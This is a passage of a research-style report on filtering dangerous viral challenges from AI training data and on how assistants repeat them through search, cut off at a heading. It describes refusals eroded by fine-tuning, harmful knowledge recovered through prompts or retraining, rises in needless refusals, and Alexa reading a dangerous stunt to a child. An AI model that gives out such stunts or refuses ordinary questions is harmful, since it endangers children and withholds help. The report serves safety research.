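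KORA, a 2026 benchmark that tests how safely chatbots talk to children, has a category for encouraging "participation in dangerous viral challenges", alongside gambling and high-pressure spending. More than 30 child-safety experts helped develop KORA. It grades chatbot answers, so a developer would have to adapt its definition to filter web pages. CAREBench, another child-safety benchmark from 2026, has 12 categories, mostly about emotional dependence on AI and adults who prey on children, and none covers stunts.

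Video platforms distinguish dangerous challenges from self-harm better than most classifiers do. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) shows that TikTok's guidelines list "Dangerous Activity and Challenges" separately from suicide and self-harm. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* makes a similar distinction for the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, counting a video as self-injury if harm is the goal and as risk-taking if harm is a by-product. That rule would be enough to classify all three stunts in the table.

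A classifier may still flag a page that fits none of its definitions well, because it learns from examples as well as category names. A page about fainting teenagers, for instance, might resemble the self-harm pages it was trained on. A developer can also change the definitions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that users can put their own category descriptions in Llama Guard's prompt, so adding one for challenges would take minutes. Testing it would require a set of labelled challenge pages, which nobody seems to have published.

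### New names

A classifier breaks text into word pieces and learns which combinations tend to appear in harmful pages. If its training data includes the 2020 wave, "Benadryl challenge" could become a strong sign of danger. A classifier trained in 2019 would have learned "Benadryl" mainly from pages about allergies.

The name of a new stunt may not suggest any danger. For instance, "colander challenge", the invented example from earlier, doesn't suggest a hand injury. The classifier then has to rely on the rest of the page. Detailed instructions may be enough, because fainting, burns and large doses were known dangers before the challenge existed. A post that only names the challenge and asks who is trying it tonight gives the classifier almost no information to use.

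Adding a challenge's name to a blocklist is of limited help. *Kiki Kills* (2018) describes a classifier for the Kiki challenge, in which people danced to a Drake song, sometimes beside a moving car. Two people labelled 2,000 videos by whether each showed a situation that needed the police or an ambulance. 220 did, so a filter that removed every Kiki video would have had a precision of 11%. The team also found 703 hashtags in common use around the challenge, far more than a moderator would think to list.

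The Kiki team collected its data from 20 June to 10 September 2018 and published the work in December. A classifier built this way for a short fad could easily be ready only after most people had lost interest.

### Slang and harmless-sounding words

Young people's slang can hide a risk even when a model knows roughly what the words mean. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested four models on 100 expressions popular with people born since 2010 and compared the models with 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators.

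| Group | Understood the basic meaning | Recognised the safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 42% |
| Gemini | 62% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 33% |

The models did about as well as the professional moderators, so having moderators review the flags might not close the gap with young users. The young users' near-perfect scores are less surprising because the answer key was based on young people's explanations. The models also saw each expression on its own, whereas a web page would give some context.

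The expressions were general slang from gaming, social media and video, and Mehta and Giunchiglia mainly examined the risks of harassment and manipulation. The models they tested are now old. Current models can probably interpret the 100 expressions, but teenagers now have new slang. The gap between interpreting a phrase and recognising its risk seems more likely to apply to challenges than the exact percentages do. According to *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), one reason for such gaps is that detectors usually learn from examples labelled by adults, who may see nothing wrong with language that young people find hurtful.

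Slang also causes false alarms. Mehta and Giunchiglia found that the models wrongly flagged expressions common among minority youth 23% more often. C4's word filter had a similar bias against African American English.

Some people disguise harmful posts. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* found that 11% of 1,755 harmful videos used euphemisms, irony or a positive description, such as "dimple art" for self-harm, and 23% obscured the harmful part with irrelevant slogans, emojis or visual effects. Disguised videos were more likely than undisguised ones to stay online past the first month.

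The disguise works even better in a text corpus, where a caption such as "dimple art" may be all that the classifier sees. In the same study, a classifier that used only text found 82% of the harmful videos but wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless ones, while one that also examined the footage found 92% and wrongly flagged 3.4%. The second was also a larger and newer model, which must explain part of the improvement. About a third of the harmful videos in the dataset were sexual content involving minors, and only about one in nine showed life-threatening risks, so these scores don't measure how well either classifier detects dangerous stunts.

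Training on examples also mattered. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the written category definitions but no training on these videos, found only 31% of the harmful ones.

### How quickly does accuracy fall?

Classifiers usually get worse as text becomes less like their training data. *Drift Happens* (2026) measured this by training models on scientific papers up to a certain date and testing them on later ones. Six of the models declined modestly, losing 2.5% to 2.9% on a measure of how well they ranked papers by topic.

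*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier for questions on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites for 52 weeks. When the team trained it only once, its performance declined gradually but substantially over the year. Retraining it every quarter clearly improved its performance each time and kept it more accurate throughout.

Harmful text probably changes faster than scientific writing, because some people who post stunts want to avoid detection, while scientists want readers to recognise their subject. A small average decline can also hide a serious failure on new topics. Suppose that, of every 100 harmful pages, 95 are about old topics and five are about a new challenge. If a classifier finds 90% of the old-topic pages but only 20% of the new ones, its overall recall is still 86.5%, and a developer who checked only that number could miss the failure.

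*DriftGuard* (2026) argues that a toxicity filter can miss more of the harmful text even when text as a whole stays much the same. It proposes monitoring changes in harmful text separately, estimating the risk of missed cases, and updating the classifier when those signals rise. For viral challenges, someone would still have to find and label examples of the new stunt.

Even a filter's scores for old text can change if its provider updates the filter. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, cites a 2023 finding that scores from the comment-scoring tool Perspective API varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models being compared. The same tool and threshold may therefore remove different pages in different years.

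Retraining a classifier every quarter would have been too slow for the laundry-pod challenge, because cases more than doubled within days. It could have worked for the Benadryl challenge, which has kept coming back since 2020, so the old examples are still useful.

A direct test on new challenges would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train a classifier on pages about challenges up to 2023 and test it on challenges that started later. They could also replace the challenge's name in each test page with an invented one. If scores fell sharply after the replacement, the classifier would be relying on the name and would probably miss the next new challenge.

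### Five million flags for 8,000 pages

Dangerous challenges are so rare that even a classifier that recognised new ones well would wrongly flag many harmless pages. The published test sets contain a far higher share of harmful material than the web does. In the Douyin and Kwai study, half the test videos were harmful, and the best classifier had a precision of 96%. If only one video in 100 were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to 21%.

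Filtering a web crawl is harder still. Suppose the crawl has a billion pages, including 10,000 about dangerous challenges that should be caught. A classifier with 80% recall that wrongly flags 0.5% of all other pages would catch 8,000 of the challenge pages and wrongly flag about five million others. Only about one flag in 626 would be correct.

These numbers are assumptions, but even with 100,000 challenge pages, precision would be only 1.6%. The false-alarm rate is plausible, given that TTP flagged 0.9% of Common Crawl as toxic self-harm, counting correct and incorrect flags together. The table shows the effect of lowering that rate.

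| Harmless pages wrongly flagged | Challenge pages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.05% | 8,000 | 500,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.005% | 8,000 | 50,000 | 14% |
| 0.0008% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless page in 125,000. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, a tester would have to run it on about 375,000 harmless pages without a single false alarm, but HarmFormer's test set had 14,000 pages in total.

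Reviewing the five million flags by hand isn't practical either. At 30 seconds a page, it would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. Egal and Taskin raise the same problem with detecting abuse in children's chats, where a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary complaints about a parent who shouted.

Deleting every flagged page would probably remove many news reports, poison-centre pages and medical articles, which a model needs in order to explain why a stunt is dangerous. The total loss would be small, since five million pages are only 0.5% of the crawl and quality filters routinely remove far more.

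Searching for challenge names and related words first would take less compute and leave the classifier fewer harmless pages to check. If the search narrowed the billion pages to one million, including 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones, a classifier with the same error rates would catch 7,200 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, for a precision of 59%. In practice, the remaining harmless pages would be mostly reports and warnings, which are harder to tell apart from instructions. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, precision would fall to 13%. That is still about 80 times the precision of running the classifier on the whole crawl, but a search for known names will not find a challenge that nobody has listed yet.

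## What happens to a model when harmful pages are removed, rewritten or labelled?

Removing pages about a specialised subject makes a model worse at that subject, and the loss is hard to reverse. Removal helps less with dangerous challenges, because most of them can be explained in a sentence and a model needs information about a challenge to warn anyone against it. In one team's experiments, a model trained only on harmless pages complied with harmful requests more often than a model trained on everything. Rewriting the harmful pages and adding examples of refusals made the model safer. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on dangerous challenges.

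### Why remove anything?

Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and people can often get at it with a cleverly worded prompt.

Further training that has nothing to do with safety can also accidentally weaken the refusals. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it (trained it a little more) on a small set of maths word problems. After that, 38.8% of harmful requests succeeded, nearly four times as many as before. A company that fine-tunes a free model to help with homework could weaken its refusals without noticing, and its users would be around the age of people who try viral challenges.

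A model that never learned the dangerous material can't return to it in this way, which is the main argument for removal.

### Removing text about weapons

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested removing harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small language model to score each page for harmful content, removed the pages that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

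Both models took a multiple-choice test on science relevant to such weapons. The unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the margin over guessing by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code and prose did not drop significantly.

The 33% amounts to only about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions, and the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. Still, the experiment showed that a developer can remove some of that knowledge without obvious damage to the model's other knowledge.

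In Chen and colleagues' study, the classifier that did best on invented test documents didn't help as a second check on real pages, and the model's weapons score even rose slightly. They suspect that the real pages differed too much from the invented ones. A filter for dangerous challenges would also need testing on real forum posts and news stories.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more aggressively. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and removed every page that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, a classifier could restore some of the pages removed from a short final stage. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

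The team tested the models on 868 questions, after removing any that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.2% right, compared with 34.7% under the strict filter and 33.9% under the gentler one. Guessing would score 25%, so both filters cut the model's lead over guessing by about half. The filtered models showed no clear decline in general abilities.

The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they resisted more than ten times as well as models that had only received safety training after their initial training.

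### When the prompt supplies the missing page

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. An assistant that searches the web could therefore repeat instructions for a stunt even if its training data contained none.

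A filtered model could probably also pass on a poison centre's warning if the warning were in its prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject. It made models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with an abstract. Circuit breaking looks like a poor choice for viral challenges, because a model that couldn't process text about Benadryl overdoses would have trouble relaying the advice on how to respond to one.

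### Does a model need to have seen the danger?

The best-known objection to removal comes from research on toxic (rude or abusive) language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. When they removed pages that the comment-scoring tool Perspective API rated as toxic, the models wrote less toxic text but also became worse at identifying it. They had fine-tuned every model on the identification task before testing it, but this did not make up for the missing pages.

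Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus posts from the message board 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

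| Treatment after the main training | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering finds the pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The 4chan posts seem to have made that pattern more distinct. The model trained on them was the more toxic of the two without treatment, but the less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, though weak steering had little effect on its predictions.

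The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Under strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attacks succeeded against the model trained on 4chan posts, compared with 46% against the model trained without them. This difference of 15 attacks could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence that a corpus needs more instructions for stunts, because they measured rudeness rather than danger. 4chan posts also made up a tenth of their mix, far more than challenge pages could in any real crawl. The narrower point that a model can't easily avoid something it can't tell apart from everything else may still apply to dangerous challenges.

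A model does not always need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models learned this better than an unfiltered one.

Explaining is harder than refusing, but a parent who asks about the Benadryl challenge needs an explanation. The filtered models gave very poor ones. On common health questions, another model rated their answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

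O'Brien and colleagues suggest reconciling these findings by the kind of thing being removed. They expect removal to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, such as how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory. They expect it to work badly for tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. They tested this on a filtered model from Maini and colleagues, which was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered version and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. Both models were small, so larger ones might behave differently, but the distinction fits all of the results above.

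### Rewriting and labelling

*Safety Pretraining* offers an alternative to deletion. Maini and colleagues used two classifiers to score each web page from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe). They kept the higher score, so the system leaned towards flagging too much.

The team then treated pages differently according to their score:

- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the danger. The team calls this recontextualisation. The rewritten pages took forms such as a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a talk between parent and child.
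- Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with a reason. The team also turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson.
- For labelling, the team left harmful text in the corpus and inserted a special marker at random points, amounting to 5% of the text's length. The model learned to expect the marker near harmful content.

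The labels are useful only if the software that runs the model checks for them. In Safe Beam Search, the software keeps several possible continuations of an answer going at once. At each step it calculates how likely the label is to come next in each continuation, and drops the half where it is most likely. This takes more computation than ordinary text generation, and someone who downloads the model can leave out the check.

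The rewriting prompts took several attempts. An early one produced summaries so cautious that they lost important details. A better prompt specified a script that a teacher could read aloud, with every sentence safe even out of context. Making each sentence safe on its own would suit challenge pages well, since a search system may later retrieve a single passage.

### Which step did the work?

The full method cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, measured after the maths fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, ordinary safety training had brought all of the models down to similarly low rates, so the gap mainly shows how well the safeguards last. Maini and colleagues give the same figures in the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, but its abstract doesn't mention the fine-tuning.

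The team added the steps one at a time. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it, apart from the first.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
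| Labels and Safe Beam Search added | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Removal alone made the model less safe. The labels, together with the search that depends on them, improved safety the most, followed by rewriting. The moral lessons contributed the least of the four by the paper's own numbers, although the paper credits them with the largest gain. Their share could have been different if the team had added them earlier, because each step had less left to fix than the one before.

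The timing of the labels also mattered. When the team added them only in the later safety training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the maths, compared with about 8% when the labels were there from the start.

For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four models of the same size. Three began seeing the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, with only safe pages before that. The fourth saw only safe pages throughout and was the least safe immediately after this training. Starting after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, but with Safe Beam Search the labels generally worked best when introduced from the beginning.

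This result supports the earlier finding but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two teams overlap and used the same rewritten data. It also suggests that a developer could add rewritten pages about a new challenge partway through a training run and still get some benefit.

Neither team found much harm to general abilities, but the effect on harmless questions is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest rise in needless refusals in their introduction but report no loss of helpfulness in their results. Sam and colleagues found slightly more refusals of harmless requests when the labels and the special search were used from early on. A parent's question about a challenge can look a lot like a teenager's, so even a small rise in refusals could matter here.

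### What would happen to challenge pages?

The scoring guide doesn't mention challenges, but it scores encouragement of "dangerous actions" as 4 and instructions for harmful acts as 5. The scores below for the five kinds of page described earlier are inferences from that guide.

| Kind of page | Likely score | What the pipeline would do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 4 or 5 | Turn the page into a refusal and a moral lesson |
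| Participants' posts | 4 if they urge others to join in, otherwise lower | Refusal and lesson, or rewriting |
| Jokes and hoaxes | Anything from 0 to 5 | Depends on whether the classifiers get the joke |
| Reporting pages | 1 to 3 | Rewrite the page |
| Clinical or safety advice | 0 to 2 | Keep the page or rewrite it |

For challenges, this is almost backwards. A fairly small language model would rewrite the news stories, which already explain the danger. The dares would become refusals, which teach a model to say no but may leave out what the stunt is. A developer concerned about challenges would do better to leave good reporting and clinical pages unchanged and rewrite the dares.

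Here is an invented post about the colander challenge, the made-up stunt from earlier:

> Everyone in my year is doing the colander challenge. Film it, post it, tag three friends. You've got 24 hours or you're a coward. My cousin got 40,000 views!!

A rewritten version could look like this:

> Some teenagers are filming a stunt called the colander challenge and daring their friends to copy it. The dare comes with a deadline and an insult, which makes it hard to turn down. Doctors have treated teenagers who injured their hands this way. A video with thousands of views may not show what happened afterwards. Anyone who gets tagged can ignore the dare, and can talk to an adult if a friend feels pressured to do it.

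A model trained on the second text could learn the stunt's name, how the dare spreads and why it is risky. The text would not encourage the stunt, and no sentence in it would be dangerous by itself.

The sentence about hand injuries is the problem, because the original post doesn't mention them and the rewriting model would need to get that fact from somewhere else. It may have learned about an old challenge in training. For a new one, it would have to leave the danger vague or guess, and a confident wrong guess would go straight into the corpus. The obvious fix is to give the model a health agency's alert along with the post, if an alert exists yet.

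Developers could also replace the instructions with false ones, so that the model learns a version that doesn't work. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar for biology, adding rewritten documents full of errors to the training data, and found no convincing benefit over filtering. In several tests, the false documents even raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. With stunts, somebody might also follow the false instructions and get hurt in a different way.

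Rewriting has an advantage when a filter makes many mistakes, because it keeps most of the information in wrongly flagged pages. Rewriting the five million such pages in the earlier example, at about 1,000 tokens each, would produce about five billion tokens, a twentieth of what Maini and colleagues generated.

Some rewrites would be odd. One model tested as a scorer gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's automatic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Rewriting that article might produce a lesson on the dangers of sunglasses, which would waste computing but do little harm.

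### Removing a sentence instead of a page

A filter can remove part of a page and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens in two ways, as well as removing whole pages. In one, the model could read the medical words but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the software replaced those words with a blank marker.

Removing tokens was far more effective than deleting documents. For the largest models, it set back the learning of medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, compared with about 30-fold for deleting documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

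Token filtering could suit news stories about challenges, which often contain one risky sentence among twenty useful ones. A filter could remove the dose and keep the doctor's warning, the symptoms and the poison centre's number. But it would need a classifier that can pick out the risky words, and the published harm classifiers described earlier label whole pages.

### How far do these results carry over?

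Weapons knowledge is unusually well suited to removal because it is scattered through technical papers, most people couldn't work it out for themselves, and text on it is expensive to produce. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the documents and questions they used.

Most challenges can be explained in one sentence, and a model could often put that sentence together from harmless pages. If a developer deleted every page that mentions the Benadryl challenge, the model would still learn from medical pages that Benadryl is an allergy medicine and that an overdose can cause hallucinations, which is nearly the whole idea of the challenge. To remove it properly, the developer would also have to remove those medical facts, and Rathi and Radford's experiment shows what kind of health advice the model would then give.

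Removing challenge pages should work well at keeping a model from learning a challenge's name, such as "Benadryl challenge", because a name is a precise fact that comes from a limited set of pages. But the name is also what a worried parent is most likely to type. Deleting these pages would therefore tend to erase what helps a model recognise the danger, while leaving most of what it needs to describe the act.

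Some stunts, however, depend on a trick or a combination of products that few people would think of, so their instructions are closer to specialised knowledge. Deleting or blanking out the method makes sense for these stunts, as long as the name and the warning stay in.

The durability of removal also matters less for viral challenges. O'Brien and colleagues were worried about people deliberately retraining a downloaded model to recover dangerous knowledge. A 14-year-old with a phone is not going to do that, and could find the original video faster. A model is more likely to lose its safeguards by accident, as in the maths experiment, and the combination of rewriting, refusals and labels held up well against that.

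None of these experiments measured whether a model can tell a child clearly that a stunt is dangerous, which is what matters most for a challenge. The safety tests counted how often a model went along with harmful requests, so a model that replied "I can't help with that" to every question about the colander challenge would get a perfect score.

### A test on an invented challenge

A direct experiment would be affordable, since Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Researchers could invent a harmless stunt whose name appears nowhere on the web, write several hundred pages about it in the usual mix of dares, instructions and warnings, and add them to an ordinary corpus. They would then train one model on the pages as written and others with the pages standing in for harmful ones deleted, rewritten or labelled. Because the stunt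 is invented, they would know exactly how many pages mention it.

The questions should include some from a teenager who wants to try the stunt, a parent who has heard its name at school, and someone who describes the act without naming it. If the model trained without the harmful pages did as well as the other models on all of these, the case for rewriting would be much weaker. The researchers could also check how many rewritten pages a model must be trained on before it recognises the name.

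The training corpus would need to be chosen carefully. Rathi and Radford found that even their largest models did badly on medical questions when trained on ordinary FineWeb, and had to switch to its educational version. A model that has learned almost nothing about medicines or injuries can't explain why a stunt is dangerous, even if its training data includes good pages about the stunt.

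## How do challenges reach search indexes and get repeated in answers?

A page about a new stunt can appear in an assistant's answer through search within a day of going online, while the fastest documented case through training took about three months. But some of the best-known failures involved old pages, or pages that most adults would recognise as a warning or a joke, and the assistant left out the parts that made this clear.

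### How a page gets into an index

A search engine's crawler finds new pages by following links from pages it already knows or by reading a sitemap, a list of addresses that a site's owner submits. Google tells site owners that crawling can take "anywhere from a few days to a few weeks" and that repeated requests won't speed it up.

Search engines handle news faster. Google's systems once took up to 40 minutes to recognise a breaking story, but by about 2020 they needed a few minutes, according to Google's *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News*. Those times are for recognising big stories, and a local newspaper's report of a stunt at one school might not count as breaking news.

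The web is so large that search engines have to choose which pages to refresh. According to theaiengineer's *How Perplexity Built Their Search Engine*, the AI search company Perplexity says its index covers hundreds of billions of pages and takes tens of thousands of updates a second. At 30,000 updates a second, refreshing 200 billion pages once would take about 77 days. A search engine may therefore visit a busy news site every few minutes but an old forum thread only every few months.

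Assistants can also open a page directly when a user asks a question. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) examined the server logs of one little-visited site. For 57.8% of the pages that ChatGPT opened for its users, the logs showed no confirmed visit from Google's or Bing's crawler in the preceding weeks (up to 28 days). ChatGPT could therefore have read newer text than a search engine had ranked. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT found the pages without an index, because the search engines may have indexed them earlier.

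### Assistants that read live posts

Most assistants depend on a general web index, which contains little of what people post on TikTok or Instagram. Some also have direct access to a platform. Grok, xAI's assistant, can search posts on X, as the company's *X Search* explains. It can sort them by popularity or date and fetch a post with its replies. Developers who build on Grok can also let it analyze the videos in posts, though this is off by default.

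Google's licence for Reddit posts has a similar effect because the feed arrives in real time, as Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* explains. Willison (2024) reports that after Reddit blocked other crawlers, Google was the only search engine that worked on Reddit. Two assistants could therefore answer the same question about a stunt from different material, one using forum posts from that morning and the other using last week's news.

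| Where the text is | How an assistant reaches it | Documented speed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Search engine's crawler | Google notices the story within minutes |
| Other websites | Search engine's crawler | Days to weeks, though one blog post took under 24 hours |
| Reddit | Google's licensed feed | Real time |
| X | Grok's direct search | Real time |
| TikTok and Instagram | Mostly other people's pages about a clip | Depends on when somebody writes one |

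Direct access shortens the delay, but it also means the assistant reads the first posts on a platform, which are more likely than web pages to come from people who are doing the stunt or joking about it. Fetching the replies might help, since somebody may have written that a friend ended up in hospital.

### Stored copies

Deleting or correcting a dangerous page may not change an assistant's answers immediately, because the assistant may be using a saved copy. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested for saved copies in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* by putting secret codes on web pages they controlled. They asked an AI service for one code and later for a different code on the same page. If the service answered correctly without contacting their server again, it must have kept a copy of the page.

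OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept copies of web pages and used them to answer other people's questions. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. The three services largely ignored Cache-Control, the setting that specifies how long others may reuse a copy of a site's page.

If a newspaper published the full method for a stunt and then removed it after a doctor complained, an assistant could still give out the method for the rest of the day. The services also stored failed page loads, so a page could stay out of answers after its owner had fixed it. If a poison centre's website crashed on the day of an alert, its advice might be missing from answers even after the site came back.

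Chen and colleagues also found that none of the services read text that appears only when a browser runs a script, and that xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page. A warning in a pop-up box or at the bottom of a very long thread might therefore never reach the model.

### The penny and the phone charger

The clearest case of an assistant repeating a dangerous challenge dates from 26 December 2021. A ten-year-old girl was stuck indoors in bad weather, doing physical challenges from a PE teacher's YouTube videos, such as lying down and rolling over while balancing a shoe on one foot. 9to5Mac quotes her mother, Kristin Livdahl, as saying that the girl just wanted another challenge.

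The girl asked Amazon's Alexa for "a challenge to do". Alexa replied that it had found something on the web, and told her to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a phone charger in a wall socket. Doing this can cause an electric shock or a fire. Livdahl was there and stepped in immediately.

The text Alexa read out came from an article on the news site Our Community Now, headlined "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral ‘Outlet Challenge’ Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" The article called the stunt "stupid" and "disturbing". Right after the sentence Alexa read, it said that the sparks were supposed to bring internet fame, then added "(Obviously, do NOT attempt this!)". The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reports that the site later complained that Alexa had taken the description "without proper context".

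XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa’s web search results told a child to play* dates the article to January 2020, so it was almost two years old and there had been plenty of time for warnings to appear. TIME's *The Concern-Sparking Outlet Challenge Is Another Ill-Advised Challenge* (2020) came out on 22 January 2020, and CNN's *Amazon’s Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* (2021) notes that a fire captain in Utah posted a video warning on TikTok the same month.

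Alexa's software treated a request for a game as a search for the word "challenge", and then it cut the description away from the warning. Keeping the warning would not have been enough, because the girl would still have heard a dangerous stunt followed by an instruction not to do it, which is a terrible answer for a bored child. But even if Alexa had understood her request, anyone who asked about the outlet challenge by name could still have heard the description without the warning.

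A filter for harmful pages would probably have kept this article, and rightly so, because the article was meant to warn parents and only the extracted passage was dangerous.

It's unclear why Alexa chose that page. Alexa reportedly used Microsoft's Bing for web searches, but when XDA Developers typed the girl's request into Bing, other articles and videos ranked higher.

Livdahl posted about the incident on a Sunday, and Amazon appeared to have fixed the problem by late Monday, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021). Reporters who then asked for a challenge got an error message, a Fortnite game or a definition of the word. The visible fix covered that request, but it is not publicly known whether Amazon also changed how Alexa extracted passages from other pages.

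Google had made a similar mistake two months earlier. When a user searched for what to do after a seizure, the box at the top of the results recommended actions from a list of things not to do, as The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal ‘challenge’* (2021) describes.

These systems mostly displayed or read out text as they found it. Today's assistants pass the text to a language model, which can often recognise that a stunt is dangerous even if the passage doesn't mention the danger. That should make an exact repeat of the penny incident less likely, but the model still works from the text the search returns.

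### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing absurd examples, such as advice to eat rocks or to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

Google's *AI Overviews* explains that almost nobody had ever searched for how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page discussed it. One of the few pages that did was satire that a geological software company had republished on its own website, which removed an important clue that it was a joke. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum, where sarcastic posts sit beside useful advice.

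Google responded by limiting satire and humour in the summaries, and limiting users' posts where they could give misleading advice. It also tried to detect nonsensical questions and show no summary for them. It tightened the rules on when a summary appears for health questions, and it already aimed to show none for serious news.

These changes could have helped with NyQuil chicken, another joke that spread from site to site. But the software may not classify a new challenge as satire, a health topic or a news story. "Colander challenge", the invented example from earlier, sounds like a cooking contest. The boundary for news has also become less clear. In a July 2026 test of false news stories, described below, AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions.

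Google also reported that summaries broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct searches. That average includes a vast number of ordinary questions that thousands of good pages already answer, so it is a poor guide to how often summaries break the policies on searches about a new stunt in its first week.

### Few pages match a new name

A search engine can only rank pages that exist. When a challenge's name is a few days old, there may be only four pages about it, so even the worst will rank no lower than fourth. A careless forum post about "Benadryl overdose", by contrast, has to compete with thousands of pages, including those from hospitals and poison centres.

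Researchers call a topic with little or no good material to find a "data void." In the first few days, the only matches for the colander challenge might be two participants' posts, a joke, and a video caption. A local news story might appear by the end of the week, but official advice could take weeks, as it did for laundry pods, or months, as it did for Benadryl. Searches can jump within days, as they did for NyQuil chicken, so many people may ask about a challenge while there are still few good results.

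Ranking rules that favour new pages may add to the problem. Google says in its guide to ranking that it prefers recent pages for some topics, such as news stories just after an earthquake. Elsewhere, it says an older page is often better for a question whose answer doesn't change, such as why sunsets are red. A question about a new stunt is partly of each kind, because the name is new but the effect of electricity or an overdose on the body hasn't changed.

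Even when an official page exists, it may not use the challenge's name. Washington Poison Center's 2026 alert discussed diphenhydramine overdoses but didn't mention a challenge, so a search for "Benadryl challenge" might well rank it below a forum post that used the phrase. The penny stunt was called both the penny challenge and the outlet challenge, and a warning that used one name could be hard to find under the other. Modern search engines match meaning as well as words, which helps with synonyms but less with made-up names, because they have little meaning to match.

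### Planted claims

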